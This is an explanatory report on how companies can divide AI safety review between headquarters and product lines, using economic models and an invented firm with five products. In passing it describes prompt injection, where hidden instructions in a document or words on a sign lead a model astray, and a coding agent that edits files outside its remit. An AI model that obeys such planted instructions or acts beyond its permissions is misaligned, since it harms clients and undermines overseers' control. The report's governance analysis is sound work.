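# Centralised and decentralised safety review across many AI products

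## What safety review is and who can be given which part of it

Safety review is the set of checks a product must pass, before and after release, on the harm it could do. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates the engineering discipline behind it to around 1950, when space flight and some military systems brought risks that needed organised study. For most of the time since, reviewers examined products with a known purpose, such as syringe pumps or aircraft engines.

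AI has complicated this, because one AI model can run inside many products. A company that has trained a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks) can sell it as a chatbot, then build it into a programming tool and a machine that moves among people. Somebody has to decide whether each product is safe enough to sell. The company can give that job to headquarters, the part of the company that answers for all its products, including any central safety office. It can instead give the job to the product line, the unit that builds and runs one family of products for one kind of user. It can also split the job between them, but then it has to decide how. The harder the products are to compare, the less obvious it is that headquarters can review them all well.

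### Reviewing the model and reviewing the product

Model-level review examines an AI model itself, regardless of which product will use it. For instance, testers try to get the model to help with a weapon or a cyber-attack, or measure how often a hostile user can get it to break its rules. Product-level review examines a finished product, including its users, setting and safeguards. McDermid and colleagues call model-level work "upstream" safety and product-level work "downstream" safety.

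A model can do well in safety testing and still be unsafe in a product. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a position paper from Microsoft, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue that a product can inherit a model's risk even though the testers' conclusion about the model's safety does not carry over. Their medical example is a tool that writes clinical notes. Its text may read fluently but give the wrong dose or leave out a "not", and the error then enters the patient's record. Conversely, a product's access controls may make a model's failure harmless.

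Narayanan and Kapoor had made a stronger claim in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is just an email. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model is never given, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they think the argument is weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product, and that it takes judgement to tell which. The reply seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede much of it in their exceptions.

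Model-level review resembles a practice in the car industry, where the safety standard lets engineers analyse a component without knowing what vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found this harder than analysing a real design. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and the engineers had to work through every possible layout. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor. A finding that the model is unable to do the harmful thing in any realistic setting would apply to every product, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this convincingly without understanding how the model works internally.

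Most testing still happens at the model level. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes the usual safety evaluation as a test of isolated prompts and responses, with no interface and no particular user. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that evaluators who leave out the setting may blame or credit the model for effects that come from the workflow or from staff incentives.

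### Five decision rights

A decision right is the authority to settle one matter. Safety review involves at least five: setting standards, testing, approving release, checking compliance and stopping a product. A company can give each one to headquarters or to the product lines.

Setting standards means deciding which harms count, which tests a product must take and what result is good enough. Headquarters can write one rulebook for every product, or the makers of a medical tool can write their own rule for how many missed tumours are too many. Setting standards also includes the power to grant exceptions, because a standard has little force if any product manager can waive it. Under NASA's *Waiver Process*, whoever agreed to a requirement must also agree to waive it, unless they have formally delegated that power.

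A central laboratory or the product's own team can do the testing that produces the evidence. According to McDermid and colleagues, developers in older industries do much of the analysis because it requires seeing the design, and independent people then scrutinise it. The greater the possible harm, the more independence regulators and companies tend to want.

Approving release means judging that the evidence is enough and accepting the risk that remains. Palia and colleagues want every record to name the person who accepts that risk, who could be an executive at headquarters or a line manager. The US government, whose agencies use AI for very different purposes, combines central and local control. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI across the agencies, but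 requires each agency's policies to let its head delegate risk acceptance to suitable lower-level officials. According to the law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, but the agency must publish the waiver.

Checking compliance means finding out whether a line has done what the standard requires. The line can check itself against a list, or headquarters can pull files and read them. Checking continues after release because products change. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for tracking evidence about AI systems in use, would put an expiry date on each piece of evidence.

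If headquarters and the line both have the power to stop a product, which means withdrawing it or switching it off, either can do so without the other's agreement. A release that both must approve needs that agreement, so either can block it.

If a company assigns each of the five rights entirely to headquarters or entirely to local teams, it has 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements, only two of which are purely central or purely local. Organisations also divide a single right by subject. The safety chief at NASA headquarters delegates most decisions on exceptions from the agency's mission-assurance rules to safety officials attached to each programme, but keeps those in certain areas, including orbital debris, possibly because debris from one mission can hit another mission's spacecraft. Calling a company's review "centralised" is therefore not very informative without specifying which rights headquarters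 holds, and for which hazards.

### Five common designs

The table shows how five designs usually place these rights. Real organisations blur the edges.

| Design | Standards and exceptions | Testing | Approving release | Checking compliance | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single central gate | Headquarters | Headquarters, or the line on its instructions | Headquarters | Headquarters | Headquarters |
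| Review within each product line | Line | Line | Line | Line | Line |
| Hub and spoke | Headquarters | Line | Line; headquarters for hard cases | Headquarters, often by sampling | Either |
| Triage with escalation | Headquarters | Line; headquarters for high-risk products | Line; headquarters for high-risk products | Headquarters, including a check on the sorting | Either |
| Independent technical authority | The authority | Line | Line, after the authority has verified readiness | The authority | Line; the authority can withhold verification |

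Under centralised review, every product goes to the same office and waits for its decision. The opposite arrangement is for each product line to review its own products, which may leave headquarters knowing little beyond what the lines choose to report.

In a hub-and-spoke design, a central office sets the standards and takes the hard cases, while staff in each product line do the rest. Some of those staff may be champions, who are product team members trained to apply the central standards. GitLab's *Hub & Spoke & Hub*, a page in the software company's handbook, describes such a structure for the AI tools its staff use. Each business function has a senior "AI Transformation Owner", who decides which problems to work on and checks that what colleagues build fits the central standards. Champions spend 5 to 10% of their time on the role, mostly finding uses for AI and coaching teammates rather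 than reviewing. The central platform team keeps security, data and governance review for itself. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "hub and spoke" who can approve a product. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* uses "federated", another loose term, for Microsoft's mix of central policy and local work.

Triage sorts submissions by risk so that only some get full review. Escalation passes a case up to someone with more authority or expertise. The federal "high-impact" category is a triage rule, since the minimum practices don't apply to AI outside it. Triage depends on accurate sorting, and headquarters usually has to sort from what the line has written on a form. Triage also combines easily with hub and spoke, where the champions can sort cases and the hub can handle those they escalate.

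The idea of an independent technical authority comes from the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that NASA create one to be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards, with sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The shuttle programme would still build and fly the shuttle. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick, explained the reasoning: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency turned the idea into three authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine, which cover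 all its space flight programmes.

### The three lines

Companies with a risk department often call their arrangements "three lines" or "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the best-known version, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply it. The first line is the product managers and the executives above them, who manage the risk. The second is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who help the managers but also monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which examines everyone else's work and reports to the board of directors.

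This scheme sorts people by how free they are from the pressure to ship, not by how close they are to headquarters. A compliance specialist can work inside a product line, and a senior executive at headquarters can be as eager to launch as anyone. Some accounts, such as *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), match each of the scheme's lines to a department, but the IIA insists that the lines are roles and that one person may fill both a first-line and a second-line role, as a champion often does.

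It also states that second-line independence is limited, because staff who advise on and challenge management decisions remain part of management, whatever their reporting line. This would apply to most central safety offices. Internal audit keeps its independence by staying out of such decisions. An audit team that had approved a product's release could not soon afterwards give the board independent assurance about that release.

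Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% said their organisation followed the scheme. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, only some evidence in favour of internal audit on its own. He also collects criticisms of the scheme, including one directly relevant to headquarters, that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

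### What makes products unrelated

In this report, products are unrelated when they differ in their users, setting, hazards and applicable law, even if they run on the same model. This is a matter of degree. Two banks' customer-service chatbots are much more closely related than a chatbot and a forklift. Palia and colleagues compare twelve kinds of AI product and add useful questions about what a product can do without approval, whether anyone would notice a failure, and whether they could undo it.

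When unrelated products run on the same model, a flaw in the model can appear in all of them at once. Safety engineers use the term "common-mode failure" when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software. McDermid and colleagues think this is an obvious worry for AI. Even two different models will probably have similar weaknesses if they share training data, and a safety filter built from the same model as the product may fail along with it.

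Other hazards come from the setting in which a product is used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who move unpredictably, so the makers must limit its force and take great care over its control software. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to turn off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Many hazards require both a weakness in the model and a setting where that weakness can cause harm. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, therefore recommends that evaluators trace the whole path from model to harm.

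### An invented company

Suppose a company called Ardley has trained one AI model and sells it in five product lines.

| Product line | Users | A hazard of the setting | Law that applies, broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Anyone | A distressed person takes bad advice | Consumer and data protection |
| Coding agent | Programmers at client firms | The agent changes files it should not touch | Contracts and cybersecurity |
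| Radiology assistant | Hospital doctors | A tired doctor accepts a missed tumour | Medical devices |
| Children's toy | Children, with parents nearby or not | A child confides in it or copies what it suggests | Toy safety and children's privacy |
| Warehouse robot | Warehouse staff | The robot moves while someone is repairing it | Machinery and workplace safety |

The coding agent writes and edits software by itself. Headquarters has tested its model for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the model follows it. Headquarters knows how often this works and whether the latest version resists it better. The toy team has also told it, but not the coding team, about a similar case. The coding team knows that several large clients let the agent put its changes into live software before anyone reads them, and that users elsewhere tend to click "approve"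 without looking. Neither fact would alter the model's test score. Palia and colleagues describe an agent that does the job it was given but also edits files outside its remit. To catch this, a tester has to compare the files the agent changed with what the user asked for and was entitled to ask for. This takes a realistic copy of a client's code and someone who understands the client's permissions. Headquarters could build such a test, but very little of it would be useful for the robot.

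The warehouse robot uses the same model to take spoken orders and to interpret what its cameras see. Headquarters knows that the model sometimes obeys words in an image, so a sign taped to a shelf could send the robot down the wrong aisle. The coding agent has the same weakness in another form, and someone who had seen only one of the two products could easily mistake it for a fault in that product alone. Headquarters does not know that restarting the robot after a repair takes twenty minutes, and that the night shift has therefore stopped switching it off before clearing a jam. The robot team knows this because its engineers visit the sites, and they could not have learned it by testing the model.

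## What theory says about who should decide

Ardley's headquarters did not know that the night shift had stopped switching off the robot. Economists have argued for decades over how much a central office can do about such ignorance. The dispute began with national economies. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, concluded that one authority could not plan production for a whole country because nobody could bring the necessary knowledge together in one place.

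Hayek distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might hold it best, although somebody still has to choose the experts. The other kind is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle this week. Hayek thought this kind could not reach a central authority as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. For example, if Ardley's robot team filed a form with the entry "power switch fitted and tested", the entry could be true of every warehouse and still leave out that nobody uses the switch in one of them.

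This argument supports letting the "man on the spot" decide, but only within limits. Hayek allowed that others could use local knowledge if they decided with the local person's active cooperation, so a headquarters inspector who spends a night in the warehouse can get round much of the problem. He also tied the argument to change. If conditions stayed the same, a detailed central plan would be far less difficult to draw up. He insisted, too, that the man on the spot needs information from outside. In a market, prices supply it. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more, not why. A company has no such number for danger. The robot team has to know that the model obeys words on a sign, and a notice that the model had become 10% riskier would not help them. So even on Hayek's argument, headquarters has to tell the product lines a good deal about the model.

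### Too many products to know about

Hayek took the centre's ignorance as given, but Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, treated it as partly a choice, since a boss can usually find something out by spending time on it. They distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over the decision). For example, an executive who signs whatever the product team sends her has only formal authority.

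Their model has a principal (here, headquarters) and an agent (here, a product line), who must pick one project out of several, or none. At the start neither knows which projects are good. Headquarters makes an effort and learns everything with probability E, and the line does the same with probability e. The surer either wants to be, the more each further bit of certainty costs. If headquarters finds out, it picks its own favourite project, which is worth B to it. If only the line finds out, it recommends the project it likes best, which on average is worth αB to headquarters. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the line's choice also suits headquarters. Headquarters accepts the recommendation, because a guess of its own would probably turn out worse. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. With g(E) as the cost of finding out, headquarters can expect

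E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

Each side's effort discourages the other's. Headquarters investigates less if the line is diligent and shares its aims. The line investigates less if headquarters keeps overruling it, because its work is then wasted. In the model, this loss of initiative is the main reason to delegate.

Now give headquarters m product lines instead of one. Its cost depends on its total attention, mE, so it investigates each line up to the point where

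(1 − αe)·B = g′(mE).

The left side is the gain from being slightly more likely to know about one product. The right side is the added burden on headquarters of learning this, given everything else it is looking into. That burden rises with mE, so a larger m lowers E.

This can happen fast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let B = 1 and α = 0.6, and let the line gain 0.8 from getting its favourite. Suppose the effort of finding out reduces headquarters' payoff by (mE)² and the line's by e²/2. With one product line, headquarters knows enough to decide 34% of the time, and the line decides 35% of the time. With Ardley's five lines, headquarters decides in 5% of cases and the lines in just over 70%. Headquarters holds every formal right in both examples.

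In Aghion and Tirole's model, the most profitable firm is always overloaded. Its boss has more subordinates than he or she can comfortably supervise, and they show more initiative because the boss is too busy to interfere. Headquarters' payoff per product also rises in the invented example, from 0.43 to 0.47. But the result assumes that the line's favourite project never leaves headquarters worse off than doing nothing, which suits investment projects better than safety. Headquarters loses some profit if it approves a mediocre factory without checking it, but a child could be injured if it approves the children's toy that way.

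A footnote in the paper addresses this, and it may matter more for safety review than the main result. If one of the projects would do real damage, a headquarters that knows nothing about them can still use its formal authority well by refusing to sign until the line shows that its proposal is not the damaging one. Headquarters has to know what proof to ask for, and the proof has to be "hard" information, meaning information it can verify. A log of the robot's braking tests is hard information, while the team's assurance that its customers are careful is soft.

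Who holds the right of approval also affects what headquarters learns. In the model, a product line that headquarters can overrule withholds its early information if their interests differ enough, because sharing it would only help headquarters overrule the line. A line with the final say has no such reason to withhold information. If Ardley's coding team never told headquarters about the clients who let the agent's changes go live unread, it may have been acting sensibly given its own interests.

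Deadlines weaken central approval further. When a product will soon be obsolete, every week of checking loses sales, so headquarters checks briefly, or approves without checking if it trusts the line enough. It could instead let the lines release freely and stop products afterwards. In the model, it intervenes only when the loss from letting a project run exceeds the cost of reversing it. This saves headquarters a lot of attention, but the public bears the risk from the time a product is released until it is stopped.

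### The cost of bias and the cost of ignorance

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the line has to work to get information. Often, though, the line already has the information, and headquarters must choose between asking for it and handing over the decision. The economist Wouter Dessein compared these two options in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

Suppose the decision is how much freedom to give the coding agent, on a scale from 0 (it may only suggest changes) to 1 (it may do anything the client can). The right amount depends on the clients. The coding team knows it exactly, while headquarters knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The team would like 0.1 more freedom than headquarters thinks right, perhaps because a freer agent is easier to sell. Count the loss from a wrong decision as the square of the error. If the team decides, it always overshoots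 by 0.1, so the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. If headquarters decides without knowing the right amount, its best choice is 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of the right amount, 1/12 or about 0.083. This is about eight times the loss from the team's bias. The two losses are equal when the bias is √(1/12), about 0.29, and with a larger bias the expected loss is smaller if headquarters decides.

Headquarters could also ask the team, but the team has a reason to exaggerate, and headquarters knows it. In Crawford and Sobel's standard model of such conversations, the team can then believably report only a rough category. With a bias of 0.1, there are two categories, "low" and "high", divided at 0.3. Headquarters chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A team whose clients call for exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices,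 so it has nothing to gain by lying. Headquarters' expected loss is about 0.031, much lower than if it decided without asking but about three times as high as if it let the team decide.

Dessein showed that this holds generally as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with headquarters' uncertainty. He also found that headquarters is typically worse off keeping a veto than handing over the decision entirely, unless the conflict is extreme. This finding counts against leaving safety review to product lines while requiring central approval for releases.

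Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that this result can fail if the conflict itself depends on something only the better-informed side knows. Ardley's coding team might agree with headquarters about nearly every release and disagree only when a large client is waiting, which headquarters cannot see. In the paper's laboratory experiment, a worker knew which of four situations had arisen and a manager did not. In three of the situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they clashed. Managers often kept the decision and relied on what workers told them, which worked better than the simplest theoretical predictions.

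Managers in the experiment could also delegate with restrictions, by striking projects off the list before the worker chose, and they struck off more when a clash was more likely. But the project that would hurt the manager most in a clash was also the best one for both sides in another situation, and ruling it out there cut each side's payoff from 100 to 10. Similarly, a rule at Ardley that no product may act without human approval would prevent a biased team's worst choices, but it would also hold back products that could safely act without approval.

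Approving a release is a yes-or-no decision, unlike setting a level of freedom. *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models such decisions. The informed party recommends the good projects and some doubtful ones, but not so many that the party with formal authority stops trusting its recommendations. The stronger the informed party's bias, the more bad projects are accepted. If the party with authority has no information of its own, following the advice produces the same result as delegating the decision. Central sign-off on a release is therefore useful only if headquarters has some knowledge of its own or demands proof.

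### Fitting the product and fitting the company

The discussion so far has treated each product separately, but companies often also want their products to be consistent with each other. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that wanting consistency doesn't necessarily mean headquarters should decide.

Take Ardley's chatbot and its toy, and let each product's decision be how strictly it refuses to discuss medicines. Each has a level that would suit its own users, θ₁ for the chatbot and θ₂ for the toy, and only the product's own manager knows it. If the chatbot's actual level is d₁ and the toy's is d₂, the chatbot's profit is

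K − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)².

K is the most the product could earn. The first squared term is the loss from serving its users poorly, and the second is the loss from not matching the other product, for instance because engineers must maintain two versions of a filter. δ is the importance of matching. The toy's profit has the same form. Headquarters wants the highest total profit, but each manager gives weight λ to his own product's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. A manager with λ = ½ is impartial, and one with λ = 1 cares only about his own product.

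Managers exaggerate whether headquarters decides or they decide for themselves. If headquarters decides, it will settle on a compromise, so a manager whose users need slightly stricter refusals claims that they need much stricter ones. The more headquarters values consistency, the closer together it sets the products' rules, and the more the managers exaggerate. If the managers decide for themselves after talking to each other, they exaggerate less as consistency becomes more important, because each wants to know what the other will do and benefits from being understood. Headquarters always learns more from the managers than they learn from each other, but the difference shrinks as the need for consistency grows.

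Local decisions are better if λ is below 17/28 (about 0.61), however important consistency is. They are also better for any λ if consistency matters little enough. Decisions by headquarters are better only when managers are clearly partial and consistency is clearly important. The table applies the formulas of Alonso and colleagues to three cases, with losses given as shares of the total variance in what the two products' users need.

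| Manager's weight on own product (λ) | Importance of consistency (δ) | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.454 | 0.478 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.155 |

The gaps are small. Even an impartial headquarters that knew everything would lose 0.4 in the first two cases, because one compromise cannot suit both sets of users. If the model is roughly right, a company may gain more from making its managers less partial or finding a cheaper way to run two versions than from changing who decides.

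Unrelated products sit mostly in the bottom row. There is little reason for the radiology assistant and the warehouse robot to have the same rules for how a user should override them. But some decisions have to be the same for both, such as which version of the model is safe to run at all.

### Tight coupling and complex interaction

The economists' models leave out accidents, which were the sociologist Charles Perrow's starting point. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts hazardous systems by two properties. The first is how tightly the system is coupled. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone has time to think. The second is whether interactions between the parts are linear, meaning operators can see and expect them, or complex, meaning small faults can combine into something nobody planned for.

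Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to improvise and everyone has to follow a drill laid down in advance. He thought complex systems need local control, because no drill covers the unexpected and the people closest to the equipment must be free to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can let people decide for themselves. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so its control would have to be central and local at once, which Perrow thought impossible. He concluded that such systems were bound to have serious accidents eventually, and that society should give some of them up.

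AI products vary a lot on both counts. The general chatbot is loosely coupled as long as a person reads the answer before acting on it. The coding agent is tightly coupled at clients that let its changes go straight into live software. A shared model also couples otherwise unrelated product lines, since one update can change all five of Ardley's products on the same afternoon. The company can loosen this coupling by updating one line at a time and waiting between updates.

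Researchers at Berkeley disputed Perrow's claim that nobody can combine central and local control. They spent long periods with organisations that ran dangerous technology but had few serious accidents: air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that authority in these organisations shifted with the situation. In quiet periods staff followed the hierarchy and the rulebook. When the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant skill, even if they were junior. In an emergency everyone switched to a well-rehearsed plan. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations if they saw something dangerous.

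The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the safety of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case favoured the Berkeley group, because the military had money, discipline, backup systems and an overwhelming reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of close calls in the archives, including a test missile that an air base launched on schedule during the Cuban missile crisis. Some backup systems had created dangers of their own, and units had covered up or explained away incidents that others could have learned from. He concluded that Perrow's theory fit the evidence better. But none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion, and the precautions may be part of the reason. La Porte objected that his group had described how certain organisations worked and had never promised that others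 could achieve the same.

That objection matters for a company like Ardley. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show which habits produced those records. The organisations also had conditions that a company with unrelated products lacks. A carrier's crew works on one ship, repeats the same operations all day and would share in any disaster, which makes it fairly easy to recognise the expert and trust her. Ardley's toy team and robot team may not know which of them understands a given fault better. The sailor's right to halt operations looks easier to copy than the other habits, because the sailor needs to recognise danger but doesn't need to know what to do next, and a false alarm usually causes only a delay.

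### When headquarters wants to ship as well

In most of these models, headquarters has the right goal but lacks information. Alonso and colleagues assume that it maximises the profit of the whole company, and note that it need not be perfectly impartial between the divisions. But in safety review, much of the harm falls on people outside the company, such as a patient whose tumour is missed or a driver whose car runs faulty software. The divisions' profits don't include these people's losses, so headquarters can be unfair to them even if it is perfectly fair to all its divisions.

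Dessein's calculation extends to this case if we measure every bias against what would be right for the public. If the product line decides, the public's loss is the square of the line's bias. If headquarters asks the line and then decides, the loss is the square of headquarters' own bias plus the uncertainty that remains after they talk. How honestly the line speaks depends on the difference between the two biases. The table shows three invented cases on the same scale of freedom from 0 to 1.

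| Line's bias | Headquarters' bias | Public's loss if the line decides | Public's loss if headquarters asks and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.093 |

When both are equally keen to release, the product team tells headquarters the truth, and headquarters makes the same mistake the team would have made. Smooth communication between a safety office and a product team is therefore weak evidence that the office is protecting anyone. In the second case, headquarters has only half the team's bias, but the public gains nothing because the team is less frank with headquarters. Central decision-making clearly helps in the third case, where the team is so biased that headquarters would decide better than the team even with no information. The figures count too much freedom and too little as equally bad. If releasing an unsafe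 product could kill someone and holding back a safe one would cost a month's sales, a cautious decision made without information looks better than it does here.

The case for a central office therefore depends heavily on whether headquarters is less eager to release products than the product lines are. One reason to expect it to be somewhat less eager is that a scandal over the toy would hurt sales of the radiology assistant, which headquarters cares about but the toy's manager may not. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies have traditionally kept decisions affecting the whole firm's image at the centre, and they attribute this to the damage a division's preferred choice can do to other divisions. The whole company also pays any damages owed to victims. But these reasons apply only when the harm also hurts the company. If a product makes thousands of users slightly worse off and nobody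 traces it, headquarters has no more commercial reason than the line to hold the product back. Liability, regulation or publicity would have to create one. Otherwise the company has to give the decision to people whose careers don't depend on the release.

In the economic models, reviewers further from the product are less biased towards shipping it, but a company can separate distance from bias, as the three lines scheme does. A reviewer could sit with the robot team and visit the warehouses while her pay and promotion depend on somebody outside the product line. In Dessein's terms, she would be less biased than the product line without being less informed. This will not work perfectly, because people tend to adopt the views of those they spend time with, and a team that sees the reviewer as an outsider may stop telling her things.

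### Dividing review by the source of the hazard

Aghion and Tirole's formula gives a strong reason to treat hazards of the model differently from hazards of the setting. Their overload arises because headquarters has to learn about each product separately. What it learns about a shared model applies to all the products at once. For a question of this kind, headquarters gains from m products and pays only once, so it investigates up to the point where

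m·(1 − αe)·B = g′(E).

Here m increases the gains instead. As the number of products grows, headquarters investigates a shared question more thoroughly and a separate question less thoroughly. With the invented numbers used earlier, two product lines are enough to make it worth finding out for certain how the model behaves. With five lines, headquarters knows the answer to a separate question only 5% of the time.

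The other arguments also favour central control of model hazards. How often a hidden instruction can take over the model is a general fact that a laboratory can establish, and Hayek was willing to leave that kind of knowledge to experts. A weakness in one product may show attackers how to get into the others, and no single product line has enough reason to fix it. Headquarters should therefore set the standard for these hazards, do the testing, decide whether a new version goes out and be able to withdraw it. One error by the central testers would then affect many products, so each line should remain free to be stricter than headquarters and to refuse a new version for its own product.

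For hazards that come from the setting, the opposite answer is mostly right. Knowledge of the night shift's habits is local, goes out of date, and is of little use to the radiology team. Headquarters would learn it slowly and incompletely, and then probably approve what the robot team had written. So the robot team should do the testing and write the detailed standards, such as how close the robot may come to a person.

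It is less clear who should make the release decision for such hazards, because the people at risk are outsiders and the line wants to sell. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar problem at General Electric in the 1980s. The corporate office left its mature businesses largely to budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Safety is also hard to measure, because a product can be dangerous for years before anyone gets hurt. Headquarters therefore cannot hand over the decision and judge the line by its accident figures. Even without knowing every warehouse, it can rule out the worst options, demand hard evidence that the line has dealt with the hazards it lists, and make sure that whoever approves the release does not work for the person selling the product.

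Dividing review in this way leaves a gap when a hazard comes from both sources. Ardley's headquarters knows that signs can mislead the model, and the robot team knows how the night shift clears jams. Together, these facts mean that a carelessly placed sign could start the robot while somebody's arm is inside it. Neither group would find this hazard by reviewing only its own half, however well. This is a small example of what Perrow meant by complex interaction. Escalation may not help either. In the economist Luis Garicano's model, front-line staff pass the problems they cannot solve up the hierarchy, but here neither group knows there is a problem to pass on. The model's testers and the robot's engineers have to go through the product together, and each group needs the right to stop the product.

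Sharing control over safeguards may also discourage honest reporting. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) studied a principal who can share control over two connected activities with a better-informed agent. If the activities are complementary, so that more of one makes the other more valuable, giving the agent control of one can improve communication enough to be worth the loss of control. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and is never the best arrangement. Safeguards in the model and safeguards in the product are often substitutes, since a robot with a reliable barrier around it needs fewer safeguards in its model. The robot team might therefore understate what its barrier can do, hoping that headquarters will pay to retrain the model from its own budget. Ardley could reduce this temptation by funding both kinds of safeguard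 from one budget and making one named person responsible for the robot's total risk.

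## Worked calculations: wrong decisions, waiting times and shared mistakes

Even well-informed, well-meaning reviewers make mistakes, and they can review only so many products. The models of bias and information mostly assume that whoever knows the facts decides correctly. Calculations for Ardley can show how much mistakes and limited capacity matter. The inputs are invented unless a source is named, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

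### Two reviewers and two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can make a false pass, which releases an unsafe product, or a false block, which holds back a safe one. Suppose 1,000 products come up for review and 50 of them are unsafe. Each reviewer passes 90% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, a single reviewer releases 10 unsafe products and blocks 95 safe ones, whether she works at headquarters or in a product line.

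The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of adding a second reviewer in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985). In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at two levels. In a "polyarchy", two firms judge projects separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other. If each reviewer passes a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

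Ardley has a hierarchy if both the product line and headquarters must approve a release. It has a polyarchy if a team rejected by one reviewer can take the product to a second. Each reviewer has a probability p of 0.2 of approving an unsafe product, so the hierarchy releases 4% of unsafe products and the polyarchy releases 36%. The table also includes a majority vote of three reviewers and two cases where the second reviewer copies the first.

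| Rule | Unsafe products released (of 50) | Safe products blocked (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 95 |
| Both of two must approve | 2 | about 180 |
| Either of two may approve | 18 | about 10 |
| Two of three must approve | about 5 | about 27 |
| Both must approve, second copies half the time | 6 | about 138 |
| Both must approve, second always copies | 10 | 95 |

Requiring both approvals rather than either one stops 16 more unsafe products but also 171 more safe ones. This is worth doing if a false pass is more than about 11 times as bad as a false block (171/16). The ratio is probably much higher than 11 for a toy that could injure a child, and it may be lower for a small change to the chatbot. The threshold falls to a little over 2 if 200 products in 1,000 are unsafe instead of 50. A single approval rule for all five product lines would therefore probably be wrong for some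 of them.

A two-out-of-three vote makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. The third reviewer adds fairly little work, because they only have to look at the 187 products on which the first two disagree. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz showed that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, could make almost perfect decisions if cost were no obstacle.

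However, this assumes that the reviewers' judgements are independent, as Sah and Stiglitz state in a footnote. A headquarters reviewer who reads only the robot team's file may notice a badly argued conclusion, but she can't notice a fact the file leaves out, such as the unused power switch. If she always agrees with the team, Ardley pays for two reviewers but gets the same results as it would with one.

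Breast cancer screening gives some idea of how independent two careful people's judgements are, because two readers often examine each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, found another 82 but also raised 530 more false alarms.

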